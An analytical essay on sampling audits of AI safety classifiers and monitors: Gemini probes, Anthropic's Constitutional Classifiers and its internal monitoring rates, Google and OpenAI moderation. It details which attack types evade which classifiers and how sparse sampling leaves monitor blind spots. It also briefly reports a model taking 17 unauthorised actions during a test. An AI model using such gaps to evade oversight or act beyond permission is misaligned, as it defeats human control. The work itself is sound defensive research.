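Another test shows why the check is needed. When the researchers chose only items that the model had got wrong, the miss rate in the final month was 71.92%, compared with 15.56% for random items. Passing half the items at random would have given a miss rate of 50%. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor result to distorted labels. A simpler explanation may be that a batch of only errors teaches the model to reverse its judgments, since every item it scored low is bad and every item it scored high is good.

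These results support mixing random items into the training data. Similarly, *JailbreaksOverTime* found that retraining only on uncertain items lost most of the benefit. The results here don't measure how much the audits contribute, because the researchers didn't train a version of the model with the same selection rules but without audited items. The miss rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers capped the largest weights, which belong to missed items that were unlikely to be audited.

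### Active selection at OpenAI

Operators chose training data by risk score well before large models could label it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model that OpenAI was building in 2022 to detect hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI selected some items at random, some because the current model scored them highly, and some because their score was close to 0.5. Human annotators then labelled them. About 40% of the items selected this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of purely random ones.

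The gain was largest for rare categories. Hateful threats made up 0.03% of the random items and 0.67% of the actively selected ones. The experiment added about 2,000 items in each of three rounds, so random selection would have produced about two hateful threats in total, too few for a model to learn much from, and active selection about 40. After three rounds, the models trained on actively selected items were better in every category.

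The same selection makes the sample as a whole unsuitable for estimating rates. Treating the 40% as a base rate would overstate undesired content about twelvefold. Reweighting can't fix this for items chosen because their scores were closest to 0.5, since no other items could have been selected that way. Only the random part of the mixture can be used to estimate what the model misses.

OpenAI's checks on its annotators had a similar weakness. For each category, Markov and colleagues re-examined ten items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model had given a probability above 50% of being undesired. The second group was meant to reveal violations that annotators had missed, but it could include only those the model had already scored above 50%, so it has the verification bias described earlier. The categories are so rare, though, that ten random items would almost certainly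 have contained no violations.

### Google's ads review and its successors

In its early use of large models for ads enforcement, Google actively selected which images to review. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, reduced 400 million images from 30 days of ads to about 400,000 for a large model to review. They looked for images that were similar to known violations, came from accounts with past violations, or received high scores from smaller models. They then removed duplicates and chose a varied selection of the rest.

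When the large model labelled an image, the system copied the label to nearly identical images, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The system then used those ads as known violations in the next round. For a policy on sexual content, the process helped remove more than 15% of views of violating ads.

This is an efficient way to find more of what Google already knows about. Copying verdicts also reduces the number of calls to the large model, although it repeats any mistake. But because the search spreads outwards from known violations, a new kind of ad from a new account with a low score would probably never reach the large model. A small random sample of the other 399.6 million images would have given such an ad some chance of being checked.

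In a later project, Luo, Qiao and colleagues compared ad images with written descriptions of violations, which a large model helped refine (*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, 2024). They wanted to keep up with changing ads and policies without collecting new training data each time.

Google's closest counterpart to the running example is a system for blocking ads that are offensive only alongside a particular search, such as a revealing dress shown to someone shopping for an eight-year-old. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on labels from a large Gemini model. The small model is part of an ad system that handles about 100 billion pairs of searches and ads a day, and it blocks about one in 10,000 of the pairs it checks. The large model audits the small one by periodically scoring samples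 of live traffic.

Kumar and colleagues don't report what these audits found. The audits should be able to detect drift, but the small model learned from labels produced by the model that audits it, so the two probably share many mistakes. Google also tracks the small model's average score, but offensive pairs are so rare that even doubling their number would hardly change it.

Google's main test used a separate, larger model as the judge to avoid sharing the small model's blind spots. Measured by this judge, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous model. The judge is also built on Gemini, so it may be less independent than its different design suggests.

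Meta's *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) also trained a model to detect misleading ads on labels from a larger model, but tested it on about 2,000 ads whose labels experts had corrected, weighting each ad by the estimated prevalence of its type. This avoids using the larger model to evaluate the smaller one, though a fixed test set can't reveal later changes in the ads.

### Missing denominators

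Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems, and outsiders can't check it against the original data. For example, Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that in 2025 its systems caught over 99% of violating ads before anyone saw them, and that it blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads. Calculating the 99% figure requires an estimate of how many violating ads were missed, and Google doesn't explain how it made one. If another 830 million violating ads had run unnoticed, the share caught before anyone saw them would have been at most 91%.

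Pinterest explains its methods fully but does not publish its prevalence figures, though its published sensitivity to weekly changes gives a rough idea of them. By Pinterest's formula, detecting a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% requires a daily sample with at least 500 to 900 violations. If those sensitivity figures cover the same three policy areas for which Pinterest reports the gain from weighting, violating content makes up at least 0.05%, 0.2% and 0.8% of views in those areas. By comparison, attacks make up 0.01% of the messages that the marketplace's specialist passes.

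Pinterest can therefore study new kinds of violation in a way the marketplace can't. When the same widely viewed violation appears in its samples on consecutive days, experts decide whether it reflects an unclear policy, a mistake by the large model or an emerging threat. Dobi and colleagues don't say how many threats this has revealed. With 600 violations in a daily sample, a new kind that made up 1% of them would appear about six times a day, whereas one that made up 1% of the marketplace's missed attacks would appear in its sample about once every 100 days.

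## Evidence from AI developers' misuse screening

Companies that sell access to large AI models screen requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. Google and Anthropic have described their systems in detail, and both rely on escalation. Anthropic also samples traffic at random, but it has published sampling rates only for its own staff's use of its models.

### Google's probes for Gemini

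A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers the model computes for each token as it processes a text. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe needs very little extra compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google used the findings when it added probes to Gemini products. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each token's activations by learned weights to get a score, then averages the scores over the whole text.

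The researchers also combined a probe with a larger model, using two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If p is the probe's score for an input, the rule is:

- p ≤ τ₁: treat the input as harmless
- τ₁ < p < τ₂: let the larger model decide
- p ≥ τ₂: treat the input as an attack

The rule has no random element, so the larger model never checks an input that scores τ₁ or less, whatever the input contains. The researchers set both thresholds using labelled prompts, so kinds of attack missing from those prompts did not affect the thresholds.

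When the combination deferred about 8% of inputs to the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error rate than either model alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that the combination beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The two figures may come from different threshold settings, because sending 8% of inputs to Flash would normally cost about 8% as much as sending them all. The saving is large either way, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars overlap at most settings.

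Deferring more inputs eventually made the results worse, because Flash is not better than the probe at everything:

| Kind of attack | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long inputs | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests reworded by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

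Flash would be a useful verifier for the last two kinds. On known jailbreaks, the probe was usually right when the two disagreed.

### Long inputs as a shift in traffic

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed among large amounts of code. The linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Averaging over tokens dilutes the evidence, since a harmful request of 90 tokens is only one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token input.

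If customers began pasting in whole code repositories, the service could lose most of its protection on those inputs without any complaints, because the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs. An audit sample could reveal the problem within days. If a service received 100 long attacks a day, the attention probe would miss 88, and a 1% sample would include at least one of those on 59% of days. The verifier would also have to handle long inputs, which not every general model does well. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

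The researchers largely fixed the problem by scoring windows of ten tokens and using the highest score. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs, while a related design flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Training on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much. A developer has to know about the shift before applying either fix.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

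Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one model to check requests and another to check replies. They added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A linear probe scores every exchange while the main model writes its reply. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system decides from a weighted combination of the two scores. The probe can allow a request by itself, but refusing one also requires the second classifier's score.

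Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of 10 million exchanges, the second classifier would therefore read 550,000, the system would refuse 5,000, and 9.45 million would get no second check.

The system needed about one-fortieth of the computing that a single large classifier would use to read every exchange. The improvement in refusals is less clear than the paper's comparison with the original 0.38% suggests. Anthropic's later version of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, so most of the fall from 0.38% came before the probe was added.

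To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to try to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A serious weakness was an attack that worked on more than five of the eight:

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 |
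| Probe and second classifier | 198,000 | 1 |

The newest system had the lowest rate of weaknesses found per attempt, after about 1,736 hours of testing, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. These results are encouraging, but the counts are too small to establish that the newest system is more robust than the others. At the rate for two stages without a probe, testers would have found about 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts. They would have found one or none 48% of the time at that rate, and 12% of the time at the oldest system's rate.

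Cunningham and colleagues also found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This favours auditing a probe with a model that reads text, since the two may share fewer mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage screen at OpenAI. A fast classifier checks whether a text is about a high-risk subject such as biology, and if so, a model that needs more compute judges whether it is harmful. Identifying the subject is easier than judging harm. An unfamiliar attack may still be recognisably about biology and so reach the second stage, but many ordinary biology questions reach it too.

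The second model also has to be good at the task. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reasons from a written policy, and reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still judge content more accurately than this model.

### Review of traffic after the fact

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described a plan for something close to an audit, in which stronger classifiers that did not need to answer quickly would look for successful jailbreaks and perhaps measure how often people discovered new ones. The plan did not specify a sampling rate or the classifiers' recall. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" the measure because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize".

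The rarity of these attacks may partly explain that decision. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to build a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If 50 such requests got through, a 1% sample would probably include none of them. There may also be no such user in a given year. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, is probably a better way to find weaknesses that let such requests through, though it doesn't measure how often live attacks succeed.

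Anthropic does use random sampling inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on monitoring internal use, which looks for harmful actions by the models themselves. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the rates:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Replies | All |
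| Replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Replies | 5% |
| Actions by common coding agents that might have an impact | Prompts and replies | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and replies | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompts and replies | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads prompts and replies also checks everything the other monitor flags, so the design combines escalation with random sampling. The known sampling rates would allow weighted estimates, but these would not cover all internal use because Anthropic excludes some kinds of non-coding work from monitoring.

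A second stage then filters the monitors' flags before people see them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. Staff read about 50 of the remaining records a week. A violation that enters the random sample can therefore still be removed before anyone reads it.

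The lower rates also leave little chance of catching a brief incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute recorded Claude Mythos 5 taking 17 unauthorised actions against real targets during a test. The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic that was sampled at a rate of 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is. If each of the 17 actions was one request, the sample had about a 3% chance of including any of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

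#### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Random checks are much better at revealing a broken safeguard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a software setting that disabled the biological classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026 for about 50,000 outside contractors who worked on Anthropic's models. The setting also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

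During part of this time, Anthropic sent identical test prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that all three blocked the same content. Those tests did not expose the gap, and the February risk report did not count the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

After discovering the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because the 30 came from deliberate tests, they could not show what Sonnet 5 had missed in ordinary conversations.

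A 1% random audit with the same model would have found about 12 of the 1,197 transcripts, or roughly one a month. If the transcripts were spread evenly over the period, the audit would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one within three months. The blocking classifiers would have had no record of that transcript, and the missing record would have pointed to the fault even if the transcript was only a test. But the audit would have worked only if Anthropic had sampled from all its traffic, including platforms it did not consider risky.

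Checking text later also requires storing it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers whose current agreements bar it from storing any. Anthropic argues that some harmful campaigns are visible only across many requests, and says it has already caught several attacks this way.

### What tests can say about live misses

Recall measured on a test set depends on the mix of attacks in that set. The Gemini probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42.5% of requests reworded by another model. It would miss 6.4% of live attacks if a tenth were reworded requests and the rest were known jailbreaks, and 38.5% if those proportions were reversed. Developers have to sample live traffic to find out which mix is closer to the real one.

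Anthropic's tests from 2025 have the same limitation. Its classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set of biology questions, 72.3% of another, and 99.7% of a set of jailbreaks. Both public sets leave out the most dangerous questions, so the first two figures are not really recall. The third comes from 10,000 examples, but Anthropic made them by applying known jailbreaks to just 25 questions, so they are much less varied than one would expect of a set that large.

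A test is more informative if the classifier is trained on earlier attacks and tested on later ones. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its testers by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is good evidence that many new attacks resemble recent ones, at least among paid testers working on the same task.

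Red-teaming measures how much work an attack takes. In a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first question, but only four did so on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. This helps in judging whether a novice would succeed, but it doesn't estimate how many live attacks get through.

The result also depends on who does the testing. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that the programme's participants had missed. thezvi reads the August report as showing that the UK AI Security Institute is better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good as all its bounty participants combined.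 Such a method makes it easier to repeat the tests after every change.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and extended its probes to cover behaviour it found among them. Automated safeguards and investigators had identified these accounts, so the study can't show what share of misuse they missed.

The UK AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly. In 2025, Anthropic committed to doing so at least once a year, and to investigating within 30 days of learning about a change that could seriously weaken its case for safety. An eleven-month gap in safeguards can fall entirely between two annual reviews, and the 30-day period starts only when someone notices the change.

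Checking a random sample of passed traffic would let these reviews estimate how many attacks are missed in live use. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, sending 1% of the passed ones to the second classifier would add 94,500 checks to the 550,000 it already makes, or 17% more work. If the second classifier recognised every attack and found none in the sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 300 misses. Recall would then be at least 94% if all 5,000 refused exchanges were real attacks, but that lower limit would fall to 62.5% if only 500 were.
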